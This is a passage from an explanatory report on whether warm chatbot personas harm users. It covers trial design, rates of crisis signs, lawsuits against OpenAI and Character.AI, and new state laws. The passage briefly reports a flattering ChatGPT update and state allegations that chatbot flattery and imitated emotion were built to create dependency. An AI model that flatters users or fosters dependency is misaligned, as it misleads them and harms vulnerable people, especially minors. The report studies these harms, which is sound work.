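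| Result, with use up 20% | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Less loneliness, no less time with people, and users choose the persona in advance | Evidence against harm, and of a benefit |
| No change in the main outcomes, and the margin of error excludes 0.05 | Little harm on average, but no benefit to justify the extra time |
| Liking falls while distress at stopping rises | A warning of dependence, even if mood is unchanged |
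| No change on average, but lonely users get worse | Harm to them, which the average hides |
| More symptoms or less time with people across the whole group | Strong evidence of harm |
| Margins of error too wide to exclude 0.05 | The question is still open |

No trial of this size could measure rare crises. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users in 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time, though some people in any group that large would be ill anyway. In a group of 7,000, it would be about five people. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, a company would need about 150,000 users in each group, which is possible only by running software over the logs during a gradual release. Clinicians would also need to review a sample, because a warm persona might lead people to confide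 more, as it did in Kirk's trial, and so raise the number of detected cases without making anyone ill.

All of this would take the company time and might mean losing a popular feature. OpenAI released its flattering update because the test users liked it, and a two-week trial that measured only use would have supported the same decision. The published trials can't settle the question for today's products, because they tested models from 2024, and OpenAI replaced the model used in the MIT trial as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

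### Lawsuits and rules

*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Character.AI had settled claims from families, and it filed for bankruptcy that month after trouble earning revenue and lawsuits over the deaths of minors, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). As with social media, the settlements leave open whether the product caused the harm. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230.

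OpenAI faces the most cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They also cite its models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that it set out to increase engagement and make users dependent, much as states had argued against Meta. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has tested these allegations.

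Legislators have begun regulating chatbots without waiting for verdicts. In September 2026 California required chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and to submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). In October New York banned chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency or encourage self-harm when talking to under-18s, with penalties of up to $25,000. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to check users' ages, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Regulators can recognise a chatbot that claims to be human from a single transcript, but they will probably need evidence from many users over several weeks to show that one builds emotional dependency.
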